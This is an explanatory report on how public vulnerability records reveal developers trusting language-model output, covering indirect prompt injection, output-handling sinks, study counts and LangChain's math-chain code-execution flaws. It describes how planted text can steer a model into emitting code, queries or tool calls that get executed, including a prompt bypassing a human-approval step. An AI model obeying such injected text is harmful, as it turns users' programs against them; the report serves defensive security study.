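# What public vulnerability records show about developers' trust in language model output

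## How model output reaches other code, and how flaws get recorded

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and produces the words likely to come next. An LLM integration is a program that calls such a model and uses what it returns. Many open-source programs do this. Some integrations only show the reply to a person. Others pass it to further code, which may run it as a program, query a database with it, act on it as an instruction or place it in a web page. Model output means whatever the model returns, whether prose, code, a query, structured data or a tool call, which specifies a function to run and its arguments.

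When code that receives a language model's output can do harm with it, someone may report a security flaw. The report may lead to a vulnerability record, which is an entry in a public catalogue. The record, the patch and the discussion around them can show an outsider what the developer left unchecked. To understand a record, readers need to know something about how a request travels through the program and how a flaw gets into the catalogue.

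### One request, step by step

A small program might answer arithmetic questions written in everyday language. Its developer has the model write a formula and leaves the calculation to ordinary code, which is more reliable at arithmetic. A user asks what three notebooks cost with the 10% discount. The program retrieves a supplier's price list, which lists notebooks at £4 each. It then inserts the price list and the question into a template, a fixed text with gaps that begins with the developer's instruction to write one formula and nothing else. The completed text is the prompt. The model returns `3 * 4 * (1 - 0.10)`. A parser, the code that puts the reply into usable form, strips stray spaces and passes the formula to an evaluator, which computes 10.8, and the program shows the user £10.80.

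The evaluator is the sink, the operation that receives data and can do harm with it. The possible harm depends on which evaluator the developer chose. One that accepts only numbers, brackets and the four basic operations can do little more than return a wrong number or an error. But many programming languages have a built-in function that evaluates any expression in the language, including expressions that open files or start other programs. This function takes less work to use and gives the same £10.80, so tests that use only ordinary arithmetic would not distinguish the two. The trust boundary is just before the sink, at the point where data from a source that others can influence enters code that acts on it. If no independent check at that point can reject the formula, the program treats the output as authoritative.

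Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the same path as o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]), where T is the template, each p is a value inserted into it at run time, M is the model and o is the output. In the notebook sum, p₁ is the price list and p₂ the question. How much of each p reaches o varies a great deal. They reconstructed model calls from public Python projects, inferred plausible values for the gaps and ran the prompts, which gave 8,119 pairs of inserted value and output. They sorted the pairs into five levels: word-for-word copying, paraphrase, summary, a single extracted signal such as a score, and no trace at all. The supplier's "4" is copied word for word, so part of someone else's document can end up inside an executed formula even though no line of source code copies it there.

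This makes such flows hard to find with the usual tools. Taint analysis follows outside data through a program to see whether it reaches a sink, so it needs to know how each function turns inputs into outputs. A model call has no code that would show this. According to Xu and colleagues, established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep never mark the model's reply as a source of outside data, so they stop tracking the data there. Marking every output as tainted instead produces many false alarms. In their tests, that approach scored 47.5% on F1, which penalises both missed flows and false alarms, while their own method of first classifying what the model does with each value scored 81.7%.

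They also separate outputs by form into natural language, structured formats and executable material. They point out that if a model returns a sentence about a shell command, no code path would run the command. This is true for a shell but less true for a web page, because a browser will interpret markup inside text the developer considers prose.

### Why the output counts as untrusted

Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output. In the notebook sum, that means the user, who writes the question, and the supplier, who writes the price list. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model and changes its behaviour against the intent of its developer or user. In the direct form, the user supplies the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document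 that the program later retrieves. The attacker never needs access to the program, and the victim may be its user.

Telling the model which parts of the prompt to obey does not reliably fix this, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model processes instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next. Training a model to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking the data as data, lowers the odds of a successful attack, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the risk. He suggests that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. He therefore recommends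 that the main protection be deterministic safeguards, meaning ones that do not rely on a model, that limit what the system can do.

Output can also go wrong without an attacker. The model may misread the price list, drop a bracket, or put a friendly sentence in front of the formula. Greshake and colleagues mention unsettling replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat and factual mistakes by search chatbots, both without adversarial prompting. A program that makes thousands of calls a day will eventually run into even a rare error.

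Web developers have met a similar problem in second-order SQL injection. SQL is the language of database queries, and SQL injection happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a query and the database runs part of that text as a command. In the second-order version, the program first stores the text safely. Another part of the program later pastes it into a query without checking it, because it now comes from the program's own database, even though a visitor wrote it. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, makes this comparison in *CWE-1426*, its entry on unvalidated AI output. On this view, many flaws that people classify as prompt injection are ordinary injection flaws whose input arrives through a model.

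David C calls the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection dangerous, but his view is mostly compatible with MITRE's because he is talking about the model and MITRE is talking about the sink, the code that acts on the model's output. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query, which gives the database the command and the values separately, but prompts have no equivalent. Established fixes still work at the sink. For example, an evaluator that can only do arithmetic is safe whatever led the model to write the formula. A common exception is when the model writes the whole database query. There is then no fixed command to separate the values from, so the developer has to limit what the query can do by other means, such as a database account with few permissions.

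The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, calls the failure at the sink *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It defines this as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of model output before the output passes to other components. Its examples of sinks are system shells, browsers, database queries, file paths and email templates. OWASP distinguishes this failure from overreliance, which is too much trust in the accuracy of model output. If the model misreads £4 as £40, the formula is harmless but the answer is wrong, and trusting that answer is overreliance. If the formula opens a file when it reaches the evaluator, the failure is improper output handling.

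Improper output handling ranked fifth in OWASP's 2025 list. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August 2026 with changed rankings, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows improper output handling tenth and last, with prompt injection first. The drop is weak evidence that developers have got better at checking output, because the rankings reflect a community's judgement of which risks are most critical, and one flaw can involve both prompt injection and improper output handling.

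OWASP advises developers to treat the model as any other user and to validate its responses accordingly, but doesn't specify which user. According to a rule that David C takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. By this rule, the notebook formula deserves no more trust than the supplier who wrote the price list, even if the shop's owner asked for the formula.

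### From report to record

Suppose a researcher notices that the sums program uses the general-purpose evaluator. If the project is on GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source code, the researcher can report the flaw through a private form that requires only a title and description. The report then enters triage, where the project's maintainer can accept it as a draft advisory. The maintainer and researcher can work on a patch in a temporary private copy of the code. Publishing the draft turns it into a GitHub Security Advisory that anyone can read.

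The maintainer will often want a CVE as well, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program authorises organisations called numbering authorities to assign CVEs. GitHub is one, though it cannot assign a CVE to a project that another authority covers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the software's supplier, has the first chance to assign a CVE. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body decides. If the flaw is not yet public and the authority finds no vulnerability, the reporter has to go through a dispute procedure. When a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, other authorities should normally agree. The supplier's view of its code therefore has a good deal of influence on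 what the catalogue contains.

The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Authorities may not decide for or against a CVE solely because the product uses AI. As for which product is at fault, NVIDIA argues that a CVE for an individual model is usually the wrong scope and that the real vulnerabilities lie in the frameworks and applications around it. Minutes of the CVE Board report much the same view from the programme's AI working group. A record for the invented sums program would name the program, and might look like this:

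| Part of the record | What it holds | Entry for the sums program |
|---|---|---|
| CVE or advisory identifier | A unique name for the flaw | A year and a number, or a string of letters and digits |
| Description | A short account of the flaw in prose | "Evaluates model-written formulas as general code" |
| Versions | Releases with the flaw and, once there is a fix, the first release without it | All before 1.3; fixed in 1.3 |
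| CWE label | The type of weakness, from MITRE's catalogue | CWE-94, code injection |
| CVSS score | Severity from 0 to 10 | 9.8, critical, if strangers can reach the program over a network |
| References | At least one public page about the flaw | The advisory and the issue thread |
| Patch, usually behind a link | The changed lines of code | An arithmetic-only evaluator in place of the general one |

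These entries vary in reliability. GitHub checks some advisories for validity and completeness and imports others unreviewed from the US National Vulnerability Database. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, used to add its own severity score to every CVE. In April 2026, after submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, it announced that it would no longer routinely do so when the authority that assigned the CVE had already supplied a score (NIST, 2026). Many scores therefore now come only from that authority, and the reports it works from are not always accurate. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that reports written with AI help can overstate severity, according to forum notes published by the CVE Program (2026).

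Sources differ on which CWE labels to use for flaws in how software handles model output. MITRE recommends the code injection label in the table for output passed directly to code that executes it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, matches OWASP's whole category to two other labels, one for faulty escaping of output and one for unsafe conversion of stored data into program objects. All three labels also cover flaws in software that does not use a model, so a search by label will not isolate LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only through something the model produces or decides.

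Vulnerability records also have no standard field for the model the program called, the wording of the prompt, who could write into it, or why a check was absent. A careful author may put some of this in the description. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies that find flaws in bulk, recommends but does not require that participants record exposure assumptions and deployment conditions.

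### Reading trust from a record

A record does let readers use the missing check to infer what the code relied on. If version 1.3 of the sums program replaces the general evaluator with an arithmetic-only one, then earlier versions were safe only as long as every reply was plain arithmetic. That condition is a trust assumption, meaning something that must be true of model output for the code to be safe as written.

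A line of code that runs model output does not show what the developer believed. The developer may have expected the model to write only arithmetic, never considered the matter, copied the line from a tutorial, or known the risk and put off the work. Or the developer may have written the program for a single user on a laptop, who could run any code there anyway. Evidence of belief has to come from elsewhere, such as a comment in the code, a warning in the documentation or a reply in the issue thread. Some deliberate choices may leave no record, because the CVE Program lets authorities decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting is not a vulnerability.

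Five assumptions are worth looking for in the records that follow. The list is not a published taxonomy, and a single missing check may fit more than one item.

1. The output is what the developer asked for. The program requested a formula, so it handles whatever came back as a formula. A sink that can do far more than the task needs is the usual sign.
2. The output carries the user's authority. Suppose the sums program could also place orders. A line in the supplier's price list might lead the model to request a purchase, and the program would make it in the shop owner's name. Fixes for this tend to add a permission check or ask the user to confirm.
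3. The output is inert text. The developer means only to display the model's explanation of the sum, and overlooks that the browser will act on any markup in it.
4. The output is well formed. The parser expects one formula with matching brackets and has no plan for anything else, so a malformed reply might stop the program for everybody. This concerns form alone: a perfectly formed expression can still violate the first assumption.
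5. The prompt, the model's training or a filter will keep the output safe. The instruction to write "nothing else" is a request to the model, and no code enforces it. MITRE notes that developers may lean on input filtering and model alignment (training a model to behave as intended) in the belief that these work better than they do. Filters that block known bad phrases are especially weak, David C argues, because an attacker can reword the text in endless ways.

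The fifth is the hardest to find in the catalogue. Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher who bypasses a filter in the sums program would therefore usually have to show that the evaluator behind it can do harm. The record would then describe the evaluator, and readers would learn about the filter only from the source code or the issue thread.

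## How often the records show model output being trusted

Several research teams have read vulnerability records and counted the flaws in which a program trusted model output. The share of records with such a flaw ranges from just under 1% to 28%. Most of that range comes from choices the teams made in advance about which projects to cover, how far back to go and what to count as trust. The counts are small, and the largest is 62.

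### Five counts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied the open-source software that people use to build and run language models, from training code to chat windows. They searched GitHub for terms such as "LLM" and "agent", and kept repositories with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), more than 30 issues and an update within the past year. They gathered 4,157 entries from seven sources: MITRE's CVE list, GitHub's advisory database, four security companies, and huntr, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. After dropping duplicates, irrelevant projects and anything from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they read the remaining 597 flaws by hand and kept 529, from 77 repositories.

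Two of the authors independently labelled the cause of each flaw, and a third settled disagreements. On a first batch of a tenth of the records, their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. After going over the guidelines together, they reached 0.91 on a second batch. They attributed 24 of the 529 flaws, or 4.5%, to unvalidated model output. In 11 of these, prompt injection led to the program running an attacker's code or commands. Another 5 involved database queries, 4 involved files, and 3 involved cross-site scripting, where a script runs in someone else's browser. In the last one, the attacker could make the server send requests of their choosing. For comparison, 121 of the 529 were ordinary path traversal flaws, in which a crafted file name reaches outside the folder the developer intended.

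The share is much higher among agents, programs in which the model picks tools and the program runs them. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues took the 50 agent projects with the most stars from a GitHub search and two curated lists. They collected flaws from the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and GitHub issues that mentioned words such as "security". The issues matter because developers sometimes quietly fix flaws that no database ever lists. The team found 221 flaws and sorted them by hand into 16 root causes. The most common, with 52 flaws, was using model output directly as a tool's arguments without proper filtering. Another 7 flaws came from parsers that mishandled particular outputs, and 3 from browsers running scripts that a model had written. Together these make up 62 of the 221 flaws, or 28%. The team's description of its method includes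 no score for how well the people sorting the flaws agreed.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, worked from advisories instead of projects. They searched GitHub Security Advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for the names of models, vendors and frameworks, and found 295 advisories. After excluding 35 that affected packages with little connection to LLMs, they drew 100 at random from the remaining 260. Two annotators assigned each advisory one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. They labelled 12 as improper output handling and 20 as excessive agency, which means giving a model more autonomy or wider permissions than is safe. Eight advisories received both labels, so 24 have at least one.

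A count of 12 is probably too low, because a program that deletes a file on a model's instruction has trusted model output, whichever label the annotators chose. But 24 may be too high, since excessive agency can also describe a tool whose flaw is needlessly broad permissions, not a missing check on the output. Sampling adds more uncertainty. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen advisories have the label, the share among all 260 could plausibly be about 8% to 18%. The annotators' agreement was 0.76 on kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less affected by how rare a label is. Such a gap often means that people agree easily on the many cases where a label does not apply and less well on the few where it might.

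Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), who coined the term LLM-in-the-loop, use the strictest definition in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They took the 230 open-source projects that huntr lists as targets and matched the project names against the affected-product fields of three databases. Removing duplicates left 2,888 records. Five researchers independently labelled each record, tracing how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable operation and whether a model had to take part. They settled disagreements by discussion and left a record out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was weak. They give no agreement score, which would have been useful because reconstructing an attack from a short description takes a lot of judgement. They judged 116 records relevant to LLM software, and 41 of those, or 1.4% of the 2,888, to be LLM-in-the-loop.

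The same paper reports the lowest figure, 11 cases among 1,229 records, when it applies the definition to an older dataset called LLMSCBench. Some of the same researchers had built that dataset for another purpose. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and small programs that use them. They listed every software library the applications needed, including libraries needed only by other libraries, and looked up each library's known vulnerabilities in OSV, a public database. The 1,229 records therefore describe flaws in libraries, while the applications that call the models are a separate part of the dataset.

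| Study | Records | Period | What the count includes | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 221, from 50 agent projects | 2023–2025 | Output used as tool arguments, mishandled by a parser, or run as script in a browser | 62 | 28% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100, sampled from 260 advisories | January 2025–January 2026 | OWASP's improper output handling | 12 | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | 529, from 77 projects | 2023–2024 | Prompt injection that works through unvalidated output | 24 | 4.5% |
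| Ma and colleagues | 2,888, from huntr's 230 targets | 2023–2025 | Flaws that a model's action triggers | 41 | 1.4% |
| LLMSCBench, as relabelled | 1,229, from libraries | 2008–2025 | The same definition | 11 | 0.9% |

The five counts add up to 150, but the number of distinct flaws is probably lower because the teams searched many of the same databases and projects. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular libraries for building LLM applications, appear in at least three of the studies.

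### Why the shares differ

The choice of projects probably matters most. Agents connect a model to tools by design, so a sample of only agents has many places where output can reach a sink. In Wang and colleagues' broader sample, agent frameworks and tool-calling plugins contributed only 45 of the 529 flaws, while front ends and applications contributed 210 and software for logging and managing models contributed 124. A program that logs model calls can have many flaws, but it has less need to run what the model wrote. LLMSCBench includes software even further from the point where output is used. A general-purpose library can be in the dataset because a chatbot needs it to open image files, even if the library never calls a model.

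The dates of the records also affect the figures. The LLMSCBench records go back to 2008, long before ordinary programs used language models. The advisories in the study by Shifat and colleagues date almost entirely from 2025, when developers had begun to give models more tools. That might help explain why the study's share is higher than the 4.5% from 2023 and 2024, but its different categories might equally be the reason. None of the teams applied one method to two periods, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

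The share of records that show trust in model output depends on which records are counted, even if the classification of each flaw stays the same. Ma and colleagues' 41 cases are 1.4% of all the records they collected from a large set of AI and machine learning projects, but 35% of the 116 they considered relevant to LLM software. Similarly, the 24 flaws in the 2025 study are 4.5% of its records and 24% of the 98 that its authors call LLM-specific.

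The term "LLM-specific" can mean different things. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu examined 50 GitHub advisories published up to June 2025. Of these, 21 concerned popular applications built around an LLM and 29 concerned inference frameworks, the software that runs models on local hardware. They call an application's flaw LLM-specific if its consequences reach the model or the model's data, and only three flaws met that test. All three were missing access checks, which exposed a token, an API key and users' chats. None involved trusting model output. Five of the application advisories were for stored cross-site scripting, where text from a model might have played a part, but the published categories do not show where the scripts came from. The researchers checked each other's labels but give no agreement score. Their study therefore cannot supply a sixth share for the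 table, although its three LLM-specific flaws could easily be mistaken for one.

### Counts from 2026

The labelled records in the table stop at January 2026, and the number of reports has grown quickly since. The security company Kaspersky recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI and LLM services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, according to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*. Critical ones rose about fivefold, to 119, so their share roughly halved. These figures cover LLMs, AI tools and plugins in general, and weak access control was among the main problems. They don't show whether the share of records that involves trusted output is rising or falling.

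OpenClaw is an open-source framework for AI agents. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by 15 May. The later count exceeds the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues collected from 77 projects, so a random sample of agent advisories from the spring of 2026 could consist mostly of OpenClaw advisories. The 470 advisories are sorted by the part of the system under attack, with 39 at the boundary of the container meant to isolate the agent and 2 at the interface to the model's provider, for example, but these categories don't show how many advisories depended on the model's output.

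The newest academic count shows how hard it can be to tell which records are relevant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for programs to offer tools to models. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, published in November, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 containing the protocol's name or initials. They found 119 records, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. Of those, 72 concerned something else with the same initials, such as a Linux driver or a type of chip packaging. Further checks left 24. To test the filter, two researchers reviewed 30 of the excluded records, with 96.7% agreement.

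Eleven of the 24 flaws are in MCP servers. In most of these, the server passes a tool call's arguments to a command or file operation without checking them. A model normally writes those arguments, so each case looks like trust in model output. But He and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit server-side flaws directly, without an LLM. Any client that can reach the server can send it the same arguments. On a strict reading, many server flaws are therefore not LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities.

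Other teams have drawn this line differently. Ma and colleagues include a flaw in an MCP server, mcp-markdownify-server, among their 41, as a case where the attack depends on the model's choice of tool or arguments. Shifat and colleagues describe two MCP advisories as a path from prompt to tool to command. The missing check in the server's code might be the same in all of these cases, but the labellers had different attackers in mind, either someone with direct access to the server or someone who can only plant text for a model to read. The developer of such a server may have trusted whoever sent the arguments, without giving the model any special trust.

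### What the trusted output was used for

Ma and colleagues sort their 41 flaws by what the program did with the output.

| Category | What happened to the output | An example from the study | Count | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expression | The program ran it | LangChain's chain for mathematical questions | 20 | 49% |
| Generated query | A database ran it | An SQL feature in LlamaIndex | 7 | 17% |
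| Agent or tool action | It selected a tool or filled in a tool's arguments | mcp-markdownify-server | 7 | 17% |
| Rendering | A page displayed it as HTML, Markdown or other interface content | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface | 4 | 10% |
| Parsing or dispatch | A parser or handler processed it and passed it on | The tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running models | 3 | 7% |

These categories fit four of the five trust assumptions reasonably well. Running generated code or a generated query without a check relies on the output being what the developer asked for. Carrying out a tool call relies on the model having the user's authority to request it. Rendering relies on the output being inert text. Parsing often relies on the output being well formed, although a parser can also do something dangerous with well-formed output. The fifth assumption, that the prompt, the model's training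 or a filter can be relied on, has no matching category. It is a reason for leaving out a check and could contribute to a flaw in any category.

In 27 of the 41 cases (66%), the model wrote something in a formal language and another program executed it. Wang and colleagues have no separate category for tool actions or parsing, but their results look similar. Of their 24 flaws, 11 (46%) led to running code or commands and 5 (21%) to database queries. The two studies' overall shares, 4.5% and 1.4%, differ by a factor of three, yet code makes up nearly half of the cases in both. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both teams relied on huntr and some of the flaws may well be the same.

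Code may account for a large share of the records because running generated code is a common feature, or because researchers look for this flaw first, as its consequences are serious and easy to demonstrate. The large share therefore does not mean that developers are most careless when they run code. A program that displays model output in a web page might have an equally bad gap that nobody has tried to exploit.

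### How severe the flaws are

Of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical, meaning a CVSS score of at least 9.0. Ma and colleagues find that this share is higher than in other groups of vulnerabilities, but they give conflicting figures for how much higher. In the abstract, it is 15.5 percentage points higher than for other flaws in LLM software and 30.3 points higher than for conventional flaws. In the body of the paper, the differences are 28.8 and 35.1 points. Neither set of figures is usable until they explain the discrepancy.

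The kind of sink may explain much of the severity. A flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server gets a very high score whether or not a model was involved. The 221 agent flaws that Shen and colleagues studied had an average score of 7.89, with code injection averaging 9.24 and cross-site scripting 6.73. Many of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws involve code execution, so a high share of critical ratings is expected. The 24 MCP flaws offer a rough comparison. Attackers can exploit many of them without a model, and 14 (58%) are still critical. Eleven of the 24 allow command injection or remote code execution.

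The share of critical flaws is lower in a much broader collection. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, counts 6,086 CVEs related to AI. Of the 3,257 with a CVSS score, 11.1% are critical. The report covers the whole AI ecosystem, so its scope is closer to that of the 2,888 records than to that of the 41. A fair test of whether trusting a model's output makes a flaw more likely to be critical would compare flaws with the same sink, for example generated code that reaches an evaluator and a visitor's text that reaches the same evaluator directly. The two figures don't make that comparison, so they don't show that trusting the output makes a flaw five times as likely to be critical.

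Small scoring decisions can also shift the percentages, because each of the 41 flaws accounts for 2.4 percentage points. Whether a flaw is rated critical can depend on the version of the scoring system. An August 2026 CVE for Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for agents, scores 9.2 (critical) under CVSS version 4.0 but 8.1 (high) under version 3.1.

### Why a search by label does not work

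CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, is a suitable label for these cases, and if records carried it reliably, there would be no need to read thousands of them by hand. It covers products that call a generative AI component they cannot directly control and do not sufficiently check whether its output meets their security, content or privacy policy. This is close to a definition of treating output as authoritative. An AI working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024, choosing to publish it quickly and add to it later.

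MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities because the entry may still change substantially and because people often misinterpret it. They may apply it to other problems with output, or to any case of prompt injection, although prompt injection is an attack that can exploit many different weaknesses. MITRE wants analysts to look for the underlying cause first. Besides the code injection label, it suggests the command injection label for most cases of prompt injection, and a label for improper encoding or escaping where the program should have made the output safe to display.

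This advice makes sense for someone fixing a flaw, because the older labels lead to established remedies, but it makes counting harder.

In July 2026, GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed three CVEs with that label. Microsoft used it for a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature. Mattermost, a workplace chat program, used it for a tool that did not restrict which domains the model could request. Mattermost also used it for a flaw in its AI agents plugin that let users find out when other people had read a channel, though the description covers missing permission checks and does not mention model output. The three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 3.0. The researchers who read the records by hand found 41 cases, half of them critical, but anyone who relied on this search would conclude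 that the weakness is rare and fairly mild.

A related label, CWE-1427, covers prompts built so that outside text can pass for the developer's instructions. MITRE allows its use, and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVEs under it by mid-October 2026. Some of these could equally have been filed under the label for output. In the Strands flaw, a crafted prompt could get Python code to run without the human approval the tool normally required. The label describes the model's input, but the code could run because the approval step failed after the model had produced its output.

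The established labels are sometimes wrong or missing. Shen and colleagues found a code injection flaw recorded as missing authorization, as well as records with no label, so they reclassified all 221 records themselves. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that 18 of their 50 advisories had no usable CWE label, and 15 of those 18 were for inference frameworks. The records also have no field for LLM involvement, so Shifat and colleagues had to review 133 packages one at a time, using documentation and example code.

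### Which failures get reported

Bug bounties strongly affect which flaws are recorded. Of the 529 flaws Wang and colleagues studied, 348, about two-thirds, came from huntr, a platform that pays for reports. That share probably overstates how many are known only because of a bounty. When the team removed duplicates, it cut 894 entries from the other six sources and none from huntr, so a flaw that appeared both on huntr and in the CVE list seems to have been counted as huntr's. Still, paying for reports draws attention to the projects on huntr's list. Ma and colleagues did not count huntr's reports, but they used its list of targets to choose their 230 projects, so their results depend on the same selection.

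Bounties can also affect which kinds of flaw people report. Researchers who want to be paid have reason to prefer severe, easily demonstrated flaws, which could raise the share of critical cases. Eligibility rules can also keep some flaws out of the records. Shen and colleagues quote a LlamaIndex developer who cited a project policy under which SQL vulnerabilities generally qualify for neither a bounty nor a CVE. If other projects have similar rules, the records will understate how often programs run model-written queries unchecked.

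Keyword searches return false matches and miss relevant records. Researchers can see and remove false matches, as they did with two-thirds of the valid MCP records, but missed records are harder to deal with. An advisory might describe an unsafe call to an evaluator without mentioning that a model supplies the expression. If the package name is also unfamiliar, a search for "gpt" or "langchain" will not find the advisory. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may omit such cases. Matching on project names avoids this problem, but only for projects someone has thought to list.

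The listed projects are mostly popular ones, and three of the teams required at least about 1,000 stars. Popular software has more users who might find a flaw and more maintainers who might publish an advisory, but even its records are patchy. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues identified 89 popular LLM applications, and all 21 application advisories in their study came from 10 of them. Some of the other 79 may have been secure, while others may have had flaws that nobody reported or that a maintainer fixed without publishing an advisory.

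Small applications hardly appear in the vulnerability databases. LLMSCBench notes that no standard public resource documents the risks of applications that individual users develop. It relied instead on user discussions of its 3,859 Hugging Face applications, which yielded 50 issues of any kind, including complaints about bias and false information. Developers who build something for themselves in an afternoon may be especially likely to run whatever the model returns, but the databases cannot be used to test this because such programs seldom get a CVE.

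For these reasons, none of the shares is an estimate of how many integrations trust their model's output. A record exists only because someone found a failure, considered it a vulnerability and reported it. For example, if 900 of 1,000 integrations that run model-written code did so without a check, researchers might examine a few of the 900 and report 20. If only 30 lacked a check, researchers might examine nearly all of them and report the same 20. The databases would look identical, although 90% of developers trusted the output in the first case and 3% in the second.

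A record also does not always mean that the developer had no check. The Strands tool had an approval step, and the flaw was a way to bypass it. A check that failed is different evidence about trust from the absence of a check. To find the share of integrations that treat output as authoritative, researchers would have to sample integrations, including those that have never had a report, identify the ones where output reaches a sink, and examine what checks, if any, are applied before it does.

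## Records in which generated code or queries were run

In most of the flaws that Ma and colleagues traced to a model's action, a program ran code or a query that the model had written. The individual records show that some developers wanted only a narrow result, such as the answer to a sum, but used a general-purpose interpreter to get it. Others built a feature whose purpose was to run the model's code, but did not use a sandbox or other means to isolate that code from the rest of the machine. The two cases need different fixes. A calculator doesn't need a general-purpose interpreter, but a tool that analyses data by writing programs does, so its developers have to limit what those programs can reach.

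### Arithmetic in a general-purpose interpreter

The closest real counterpart to the notebook sum is LLMMathChain, a LangChain component that answers mathematical questions in everyday language. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of asking for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The component used a prompt template to ask the model for Python code that would solve the problem. It then passed the reply to `exec`, a built-in function that runs any Python program, without checking that the program had anything to do with mathematics. Several teams, including NVIDIA's, found this flaw independently.

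NVIDIA calls it a "naive assumption" that the template would lead the model to write only code relevant to the problem. The component was safe only as long as the model wrote what the developer had asked for, and the wording of the prompt was the only safeguard against other output.

Someone outside the project raised the problem in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not quickly mitigated it. The advisory for CVE-2023-29374, which OSV's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023) reproduces, appeared on 5 April with a score of 9.8. It lists 0.0.131 as the last affected version, possibly because that was the newest release at the time, but NVIDIA puts the fix in 0.0.141. A developer who relied on the advisory alone could therefore have thought version 0.0.135 was safe.

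LangChain's contributors took time to settle on a fix. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, an account of a security review that Include Security carried out for the US consumer organisation, describes an early proposal that relied on `eval`. The proposal stopped some of the attacks in the original report because `eval` evaluates only a single expression, whereas `exec` runs whole programs. But a single expression can still start other software, and other developers pointed out that the proposal was incomplete.

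In LangChain's later source code, the component passes the model's formula to numexpr, a Python library for numerical expressions, along with two named constants, pi and e. This is close to the arithmetic-only evaluator that would fix the notebook program, but numexpr accepted more than arithmetic, so the change did not fully solve the problem.

In July 2023, a new report showed that numexpr accepted more than arithmetic. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*, numexpr called Python's `eval` without properly sanitizing the input, so a crafted formula could run other code. OSV's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* records the flaw against LangChain 0.0.245, and Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* also lists numexpr as affected. Version 2.8.5 of numexpr began to reject formulas that contain certain characters. LangChain made numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308, so developers who did no arithmetic no longer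 had to install it. By this point LangChain relied on numexpr, and no longer on the model, to reject anything other than arithmetic, though numexpr's developers may never have expected formulas from strangers.

LangChain's contributors also repeated the original mistake in a new component. On 5 October 2023, six months after the first advisory, they added LLMSymbolicMathChain, which handles algebra. It sent the model's expression to a function in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, and that function also uses `eval`. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) lists versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0 of LangChain's experimental package as affected. Many people contribute to LangChain, and whoever wrote this component may not have known the history of the earlier one.

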